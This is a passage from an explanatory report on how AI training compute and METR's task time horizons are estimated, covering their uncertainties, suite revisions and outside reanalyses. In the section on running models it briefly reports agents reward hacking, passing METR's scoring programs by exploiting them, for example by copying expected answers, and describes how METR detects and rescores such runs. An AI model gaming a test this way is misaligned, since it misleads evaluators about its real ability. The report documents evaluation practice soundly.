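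Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's model-level data in its section on energy and emissions, which gives 5,184 tons for GPT-4, 59,200 for xAI's Grok 3 and 72,816 for Grok 4. These figures are misleadingly precise. OpenAI never reported GPT-4's hardware or training time, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that xAI disclosed nothing about Grok 3's environmental impact. It would be safer to read the figures as "thousands" of tons for GPT-4 and "tens of thousands" for each Grok model.

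Even disclosed figures can be ambiguous. Meta reported 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions for Llama 4 based on the local electricity supply, and zero after accounting for its renewable energy purchases.

### Estimates that disclosure has tested

The best test of an estimate is for the developer to publish the real figure later, as DeepSeek did for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3 using reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training reinforces the better ones. Soon after R1 came out in January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this training had cost around $1 million. DeepSeek had not said how many answers the model generated at each step, so Epoch AI used the number from an earlier DeepSeek paper and identified that assumption as its biggest source of uncertainty.

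Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek later gave the cost as $294,000. Epoch AI's estimate was therefore about 3.4 times too high, slightly outside the range for a Confident label but well within the range for a Likely one. For the first stage of reinforcement learning alone, the estimate was about five times too high.

The disclosed figure of $294,000 is also partly an estimate, because DeepSeek revealed the chip-hours it used but not what it paid for them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 512 chips running for about 198 hours and then about 80 hours, plus 5,000 chip-hours for preparing data. That totals roughly 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each, the same rental price Epoch AI had assumed for V3.

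DeepSeek published enough about V3 itself for Epoch AI to compare the two main methods. The compute estimated by counting operations was only 23% of what the reported hardware could have done at peak speed, so the hardware was more than sufficient. Some commentators suspected that DeepSeek had understated its costs, but Epoch AI thought the run was, if anything, surprisingly expensive.

These are only two cases, both from a developer that publishes far more than most. They give little idea of how accurate the estimates are for OpenAI or Anthropic, where outsiders have less information and the true figures may never become public.

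### How disclosure has fallen

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they reveal. Wan and colleagues report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. (The unrounded figure is 40.69, which the index's own website gives as 41.)

Companies have become more secretive, but by less than this drop suggests. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, two of which got the lowest marks. Every company submitted a report on itself in 2024, often with new information, but six of the 13 companies did not in 2025.

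The nine indicators on compute and its environmental impact are more relevant to trackers. Companies satisfied 26% of them on average, and OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied none. The average for compute has risen from 17% in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), but only because IBM and Writer, whose models cost $10 million or less, got perfect scores. The other 11 companies averaged 12%. IBM and Writer were also the only companies to disclose the compute used in the final training run.

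Some developers now disclose less about compute than they used to. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, reported training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and no figure in 2025. Meta's score for compute disclosure fell from 57% in 2023 to 22% in 2025, though on a revised set of indicators. Wan and colleagues also found that developers were most secretive about the models that Epoch AI believes used the most compute.

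### What missing figures do to the trend line

Undisclosed figures can flatten a trend line because the largest recent models are the most likely to be missing. If developers withheld figures at random, the line would have fewer points but roughly the same slope. In the AI Index, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI cautions that this probably understates growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish theirs. The compute line keeps rising over the same period, largely because Epoch AI estimates the missing values.

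Those estimates make the compute line more complete, but its highest and newest points are often the least certain. Stanford HAI warns that it cannot fully substantiate its comparison of American and Chinese models, because the American developers have not reported their compute.

The bias can also run the other way. Small models attract less attention and often have no published details, so the models with estimates may be larger than average. Random errors also tend to inflate counts of models above a threshold, because there are usually more models just below the threshold than just above it, so more are wrongly included than wrongly left out.

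Missing data can make calculations from a single database disagree. The growth rate of compute should roughly equal the product of the growth rates of chip speed, number of chips and training time. Epoch AI found that these three grew by 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 times a year, for a product of about 3.6. Its direct estimate for compute was 4.17. It attributes the gap to different models missing different figures. When it used only models with all three figures, the result was 4.27. Over five years, compute would increase about 600-fold at 3.6 times a year and about 1,260-fold at 4.17.

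An error in the estimates changes the measured growth rate only if the error itself changes over time. If every estimate were twice too high, the trend line would move up without becoming steeper. But if estimates went from accurate to twice too high over three years, real growth of 3.3 times a year would look like 4.2. This would have little effect on the long-run trend, since compute has grown more than a billionfold since 2010 at the rate Epoch AI reports, 4.4 times a year. A claim that growth has sped up or slowed in the past two years is much less reliable, because it depends on a few recent models whose estimates could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

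Which compute to count is also becoming less clear. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later stages, so leaving out the later stages made little difference to the total, but those stages have since grown quickly. Developers may also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one.

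A company's total spending is sometimes easier to find. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But these totals also include the cost of experiments and of running models for customers, so they can't replace the missing figures for individual models.

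## Measuring how long a task AI can complete

Training compute measures what a developer put into a model, so even an exact figure wouldn't show what the model can do. Benchmarks do measure this, but they saturate ever faster, and a score of 60% means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions. METR instead rates each task by its human time, the time a skilled person takes to complete it. One scale can then cover both GPT-3, which failed every task longer than a minute, and agents that can finish a day's work.

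METR chose to measure length because agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than completing any single step, according to its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In the full paper of the same title, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the time humans need for a task accounted for about 83% of the variation in how often models succeeded at different tasks.

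### Building the tasks

The first version of METR's task suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three collections:

- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours.
- Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds.

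Kwa and colleagues give examples from across the range.

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming for a 30-fold gain |

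Each task consists of written instructions, any files needed to start, and a program that scores the result. The instructions have to be complete enough for an outsider to follow, so a task requires much less background knowledge than typical work inside a company. METR keeps most tasks private to reduce the chance that developers train models on them.

METR added the SWAA tasks because the other two collections had nothing much shorter than a minute, so models from before 2023 could pass almost none of their tasks. METR's staff wrote all 66 SWAA tasks before seeing any model attempt them, so they could not adjust the difficulty to produce a neat trend.

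### Timing people

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the longer tasks. For HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. TH1 drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts.

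METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for n successes is the nth root of their product. If three people take one, two and eight hours, the product is 16 and its cube root is about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is about 3.7. The geometric mean reduces the influence of one very slow person. It is also equivalent to averaging the times on a logarithmic scale, which METR uses when it fits its curves.

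RE-Bench needed a different rule because people had a fixed period to do as well as they could. Kwa and colleagues treated every task as eight hours long and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours. For SWAA, METR staff answered in a web application that stopped the clock when they chose a response.

When nobody has completed a task under proper conditions, METR uses an estimate of how long it would take a person. In TH1, researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks, partly from informal trial runs and from similar tasks that people had completed. Estimates are more common in TH1.1, the next version of the suite. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each task, and that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks.

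### Running the models

To attempt a task, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and returns the result of each action. METR first tries a new model on a small practice set to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then measures the model on a separate, larger set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task, and METR now runs each model six times. It repeats tasks because the same model with the same scaffold can pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

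METR converts every result to a pass or a fail. Most HCAST tasks are already scored that way. When a task's score is a number, METR sets the passing threshold at the level of human performance, so an agent that gets most of the way to a good RE-Bench solution usually gets no credit.

Agents sometimes reward hack, which means they get a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, for example by finding and copying the expected answer. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people review the suspicious ones and change the scores where necessary. They also check whether the model ran out of tokens before it could finish. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks and faulty tasks need repair.

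### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for every task and a success rate for each model on every task. For each model separately, it fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from human time:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p is the predicted probability that the model completes the task;
- t is the task's human time;
- h is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t;
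- β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer;
- log is the natural logarithm;
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

When a task's human time t equals the horizon h, log h − log t is zero and σ(0) is one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. The difference is positive for shorter tasks, so the probability of success is above 50%, and negative for longer tasks, so it is below 50%.

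The method adapts item response theory, which jointly estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty. METR replaces the estimated difficulty with the time a task takes humans, and so expresses a model's ability in minutes or hours instead of abstract units. This assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises as human time increases from two to 30 minutes.

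To find h and β, METR searches for the values that make the observed results most probable. METR gives the quantity to maximise as proportional to

Σ w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

where S is the model's success rate on a task, w is the task's weight, and the sum covers all tasks. Confident mistakes cost the most. If the curve gives a model a 50% chance on a task and it fails every time, the sum falls by 0.69 times the weight. If the curve had given it a 99% chance, the same failures would cost 4.6 times the weight. (Until March 2026 a regularisation mistake made the fitted curves slightly too shallow.)

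With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the curve makes these predictions:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, both below and above the horizon. This model fails nearly a fifth of one-hour tasks and passes more than a third of 30-hour tasks, so the 12-hour horizon is not a boundary between what it can and can't do.

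### From 50% to 80%

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, set p to 0.8:

1 / (1 + e^(−x)) = 0.8, where x = β(log h − log t)

e^(−x) = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4

x = log 4

log t = log h − (log 4)/β

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For the model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, and multiplying 720 minutes by that gives about 71 minutes. The example is realistic for a leading model of early 2026, since METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes.

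The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours instead of 71 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was close to this ratio in TH1, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Someone who needs dependable results would care more about the 80% horizon, which can differ a lot between two models with the same 50% horizon.

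For the example model, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, although they might seem even more useful. Measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably.

### What the number does not mean

METR lists other misreadings of the horizon besides mistaking it for an agent's running time. A 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task, or that it always completes half of them and never the other half. Actual results fall between these two patterns. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

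METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a time horizon measured on them does not cover all intellectual work of that length. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons were longer or shorter. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

METR also compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who have the relevant skills but don't know the project. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an established employee does in a working day.

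A long task, in METR's sense, is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who followed the earlier faults. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide the problems among themselves.

Even a very long horizon would not show that AI can automate jobs, according to METR. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

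### Weights and error bars

HCAST and SWAA tasks come in families, such as a set of crossword puzzles of different sizes. A model that is good at one crossword is usually good at the others, so ten crosswords provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. METR therefore gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts 4 times as much as a standalone task. Without weighting, it would count 16 times as much. If every family had the same total weight, it would count only as much as a standalone task, as if the other 15 tasks added no information.

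METR calculates confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which resamples the existing data to imitate repeating the study. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. In the same way, it then draws tasks from each chosen family and attempts from each chosen task. After recalculating the weights, it fits the curve again and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

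Drawing task families first produces wider intervals than treating every attempt as independent, and these better reflect the uncertainty. Soon after joining METR, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval leaves out any error in the human times, because the bootstrap treats them as exact.

Much of the error is common to all models, because they all attempt the same tasks. If the eight-hour tasks in the suite are unusually easy for AI, the measured horizon of every capable model will be too long. Such errors shift the trend line up or down more than they change its slope, so Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon.

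### The trend over release dates

The final step is to plot each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons:

log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by b. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 213 days, so the choice of success rate changed the length of the horizons but barely changed how fast they grew. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, also found that doubling times changed by less than 10% when the human times were treated differently.

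METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so their exponential growth over time is a finding rather than a product of the method. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which grows faster than an exponential, and both fitted the 2019–2025 data much worse.

Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth. If a quantity doubles every d months, it multiplies each year by

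2^(12/d)

A doubling time of seven months therefore means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and 3.6 months means about 10 times.

Estimating a trend requires many models, because the growth between two successive releases can be misleading. Cotra put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Taken alone, those two figures imply a doubling every two months, or 64-fold growth a year. But the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that they could also fit a much more ordinary growth rate.

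### From TH1 to TH1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, bringing the total to 228. It also revised 53 others by changing the task, its human time or both. METR revised or removed tasks for reasons such as confusing instructions, faulty scoring or being too easy to reward-hack.

The main aim was to measure stronger models. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals at the top of the scale. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon under TH1 to 2.3 times under TH1.1. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in TH1, so most of the new precision at the top depends on estimated human times.

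The new suite also gave faster growth for recent models.

| Models released | TH1 doubling time | TH1 yearly growth | TH1.1 doubling time | TH1.1 yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 196 days (combined with TH1) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times | 89 days | 17 times |

METR could not compare the two suites over the whole period because it did not test any model from before 2023 on the new one. It re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. To calculate the trend since 2019, METR combined the TH1 horizons of those three models with the TH1.1 horizons of later models. The matching 196-day doubling times are therefore weak evidence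 that the suites agree, since both trends use the same measurements for the earliest models.

For the years with data from both suites, the trend is steeper under TH1.1 than under TH1 because the estimated time horizons of weaker models fell and those of stronger models rose. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times GPT-4's under TH1 and 91 times under TH1.1, although neither model had changed.

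METR switched its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. This could have explained the difference, so METR ran three models on the new suite with both frameworks. The horizons for OpenAI's o3, for example, were 116 and 119 minutes. The choice of tasks made far more difference. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

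The 89-day doubling time calls for the most caution of any figure in the table, because it covers the shortest period and is the only one of the three for which METR published no confidence interval. Even for models since 2023, the interval of 129 to 211 days under TH1 overlaps with the interval of 107 to 161 days under TH1.1.

### Running out of long tasks

By May 2026, TH1.1 was also nearly too easy to measure the best models. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

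Locating a 50% point requires tasks both shorter and longer than it. No task in TH1.1 is longer than 30 hours. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would pass about 41% of 30-hour tasks, so the suite would contain few tasks that it usually failed. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, every task would be shorter than its horizon, and the curve could only produce an estimate by extrapolating beyond the data. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, already more than twice the length of the longest task.

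Adding longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours if everyone needed the full time, and failed attempts would not count towards the human time. Sixteen such tasks, with four attempts at each, would take about as many hours as all the timed attempts behind TH1.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its next version, TH2, on November 20, 2026. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". They focused on public models and on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new suite includes much longer tasks, as well as some that are more open-ended.

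The update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, which is roughly half the original paper's seven months. It falls between TH1.1's doubling times for the trend since 2023 (4.3 months) and the trend since 2024 (2.9 months), so it doesn't show by itself whether progress sped up or slowed down during 2026. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, which is close to the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023 but not to the seven months METR published in March 2025.

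Kinniment and colleagues also introduced a capability index, the MCI. Indices are somewhat less clear than time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian write that Epoch AI's index can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to human time, but that this also makes its units harder to interpret.

METR also tested judgment, which the older suites mostly left out because they needed tasks that a program could score. Developers can also use reinforcement learning most easily on such tasks, since a program can check millions of attempts at a coding or mathematics problem. A suite made entirely of these tasks may therefore concentrate on what models learn fastest. That is one possible reason for the gap between long horizons and results on real work inside AI companies. Naam (2026) regards this gap as very large in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

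In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated the evaluations designed by newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none was useful, unless a design can be above the bar without being useful.

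Progress of this sort is difficult to chart with a doubling time. Experts have to read and grade the answers, which limits how many runs METR can score, and they may disagree about what counts as a pass. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

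## Checking whether the time-horizon figures hold up

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its runs, so anyone can recalculate the horizons under different assumptions. Several outsiders and METR's own staff have done so. A 12-hour horizon could be wrong because the curve fits the results badly, the human times are inaccurate, or human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Even if the horizon is accurate for METR's tasks, it could be a poor guide to real work.

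### Fitting a different curve

In March 2026 METR published a research note by Alexander Barry, who tried other ways of calculating horizons from the same runs. He concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6. It had the longest horizon at the time, so few tasks in the suite were long enough to constrain the upper end of its curve.

The lower end of the curve turned out to matter more than one would expect. METR's formula can be rearranged to give the odds of success:

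p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

With a 50% horizon of nine hours and a slope of 1, the odds of success on a one-minute task are 540 to 1. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, they are about 52 to 1. If a model fails one run in 50 on trivial tasks, the steeper curve makes those failures so improbable that the fitting procedure selects the shallower one, which has the longer horizon. Failures on one-minute tasks can therefore raise the estimated horizon, even though they are hardly evidence that the model can do 12 hours of work.

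Barry showed the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Barry then tried eleven alternatives to METR's curve. One gave every model the same slope, another capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, and the simplest averaged success rates over tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

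To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the results left out. The version with one slope for all models predicted them best. It gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over eight hours, so there is a reasonable case that METR's headline figure was more than 40% too high.

The 80% horizon needs even more caution. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit high and low success rates separately. A model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon. In a January note on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) called the 80% figure something of an afterthought. The reanalyses disagree even about the direction of the error. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are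 about ten times too long, whereas most of Barry's alternatives make them longer.

Moss also fitted four models of progress to the TH1.1 data. They fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. METR prefers an exponential trend to one that levels off because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. But it adds that the early part of a levelling-off curve looks exponential, and that at that stage small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling, which is close to conceding Moss's point. The data are good evidence that growth has been exponential so far, but much weaker evidence about how long it will continue.

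### Leaving out the public tasks

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks on machine-learning research. Developers could have trained models on them, deliberately or not. Barry therefore recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks.

For most models the 50% horizon changed by at most 5–10%, and sometimes it rose. For Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. RE-Bench accounted for almost all of the model's advantage over its predecessor on the public tasks.

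| Public RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small-scale scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model is also good at other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve optimising something. Its scores are therefore probably genuine. If they are, the horizon depends heavily on whether a suite of 228 tasks includes five of a kind the model is good at. Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

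### How long the tasks really take people

With so few tasks at each length, mistakes in the human times for individual tasks can affect the result. shash42 (2025) complained in *How to game the METR plot* that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that contained the horizons of most leading models in 2025. A commenter on the post noted that the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Another replied that many different curves still give an exponential trend.

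Barry estimated the errors from tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of individual attempts came within a factor of three of the task's true length. Averaging four successful attempts would reduce that factor to about 1.7. When researchers estimated the time instead, 80% of their estimates were within a factor of four. Most of the longest tasks have only an estimate, so a task listed at 16 hours might take four hours or 64.

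These errors do not simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest estimated times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated. Similarly, the top scorers in an exam are more likely than others to have had a lucky day. A model that passes those tasks gets credit for more hours than it should.

Barry tried two ways to estimate the size of this bias. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task reduced recent models' horizons by 10–15%. The other method, SIMEX, adds extra random errors to the human times, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to a dataset with no errors. SIMEX reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%. But the extrapolation is unreliable, because adding as much error as the data already contained sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. For frontier models, Barry could not rule out any reduction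 between zero and 60%.

The adjustments add up when an analyst makes several of them:

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published figure | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

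The last figure is less than half the published one and at the bottom of METR's confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Nearly all of Barry's results are inside the interval, but mainly because it is so wide. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally either.

People's failed attempts have the opposite effect, because METR leaves them out when it calculates a task's human time. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR's geometric mean of the successful times is about 2.8 hours. Counting the third person's time as eight hours raises the mean to four hours, which is 41% longer, and the mean would be higher still if that person had needed more than eight hours to finish.

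ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis made this kind of adjustment, which raised horizons by 28–47%. It also carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final figures, which widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. The largest shift came from assuming that all the human times were off in the same direction. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could become about five hours or about 28.

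Each of these variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias without more data, which he requested from METR. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks. METR would then underestimate strong models' horizons, and the real growth would be faster than it reports.

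Whether human failures should count depends on why people failed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that they should count for a lot, because people also become less reliable on long tasks. It therefore measures the longest task length at which a model still succeeds more often than the people METR timed. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. These rates amount to 80-fold and 3.4-fold growth per year.

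METR has put little weight on its data about human reliability because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. This is a good reason to doubt the 80-fold figure. If people quit long tasks early out of boredom, the human success rate on those tasks falls for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and models overtake it too soon. But the same problem makes it hard to say how much ErnestScribbler's 28–47% should raise the horizons.

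### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

Even perfect human times would be of limited use if longer tasks were not harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 using METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They compared their methods with the version that had done best in Barry's tests, which gives all models the same slope.

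Both of their statistical models replace METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible one. In the simpler of the two, the log-odds of success are

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2 t)

where α is the AI's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. They estimate f with a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined together. The spline may bend or flatten but never fall, so a longer task cannot count as easier on average. All 26 AIs share the same f. METR had tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each AI.

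The fuller version uses item response theory and gives each task its own difficulty. The time a human takes on a task predicts its difficulty only approximately, and tasks in the same family tend to be easier or harder together. The fuller version also accounts for repeated runs usually giving the same result. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Running a model six or eight times on a task therefore gives less new information than that many independent runs would.

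Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both new methods beat the shared-slope version on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement was concentrated among AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest ones the curves were nearly identical.

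The improvement comes from tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. In that range, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so an AI that can do three-minute tasks is already close to doing 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase and covers the same distance on METR's chart, but it requires a much larger gain in ability.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that between two and 32 minutes, each doubling of human time adds only a quarter as much difficulty as it does elsewhere. The same gain in ability that raises one model's horizon from one hour to two would then raise another's from two minutes to 32, which is four doublings instead of one.

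The vertical positions of METR's published points may still be a good measure of ability, even though the labels in minutes are unreliable for models with horizons between two and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, suitably rescaled, were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). Ability depends on an AI's results across the whole suite, so one flat stretch has little influence on it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

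Their result matters more for future models than for those at the frontier in early 2026. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily on tasks longer than 30 hours. If it levels off again there, horizons could rise sharply while ability improves only modestly, and METR's usual curve would not reveal this.

How long a task takes humans also predicts AI success less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that it was a poor predictor of success at understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

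### Messier work

Much real work lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. For the original paper, Kwa and colleagues rated each task on 16 "messiness" factors, which they expected to distinguish real work from test tasks and to affect agents' performance. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. Code can pass every test and still be unfit for use, for example because nobody else could maintain it.

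Nathan Witkin criticises the realism of the tasks at more length in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026). A possible defence is that METR found similar exponential trends in other fields and on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Witkin replies that those benchmarks have the same weaknesses. He says that annotators guessed many of the human completion times, that the tasks are no more realistic, and that developers train their models intensively to do well on all of the benchmarks.

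Witkin is right that these are not independent confirmations. If developers concentrate on whatever benchmarks can measure, every benchmark will show fast growth. But the objection concerns what the growth means for other work, and is no reason to doubt that models have improved on the benchmark tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended tests in November 2026 and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

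The horizons could instead be too low if METR tested models with weaker software than programmers use every day. METR reduces this risk by choosing each new model's scaffold in the practice round. The candidates include Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, as well as simpler research software. A tool that METR does not try could still work better.

### Comparing horizons with companies' internal data

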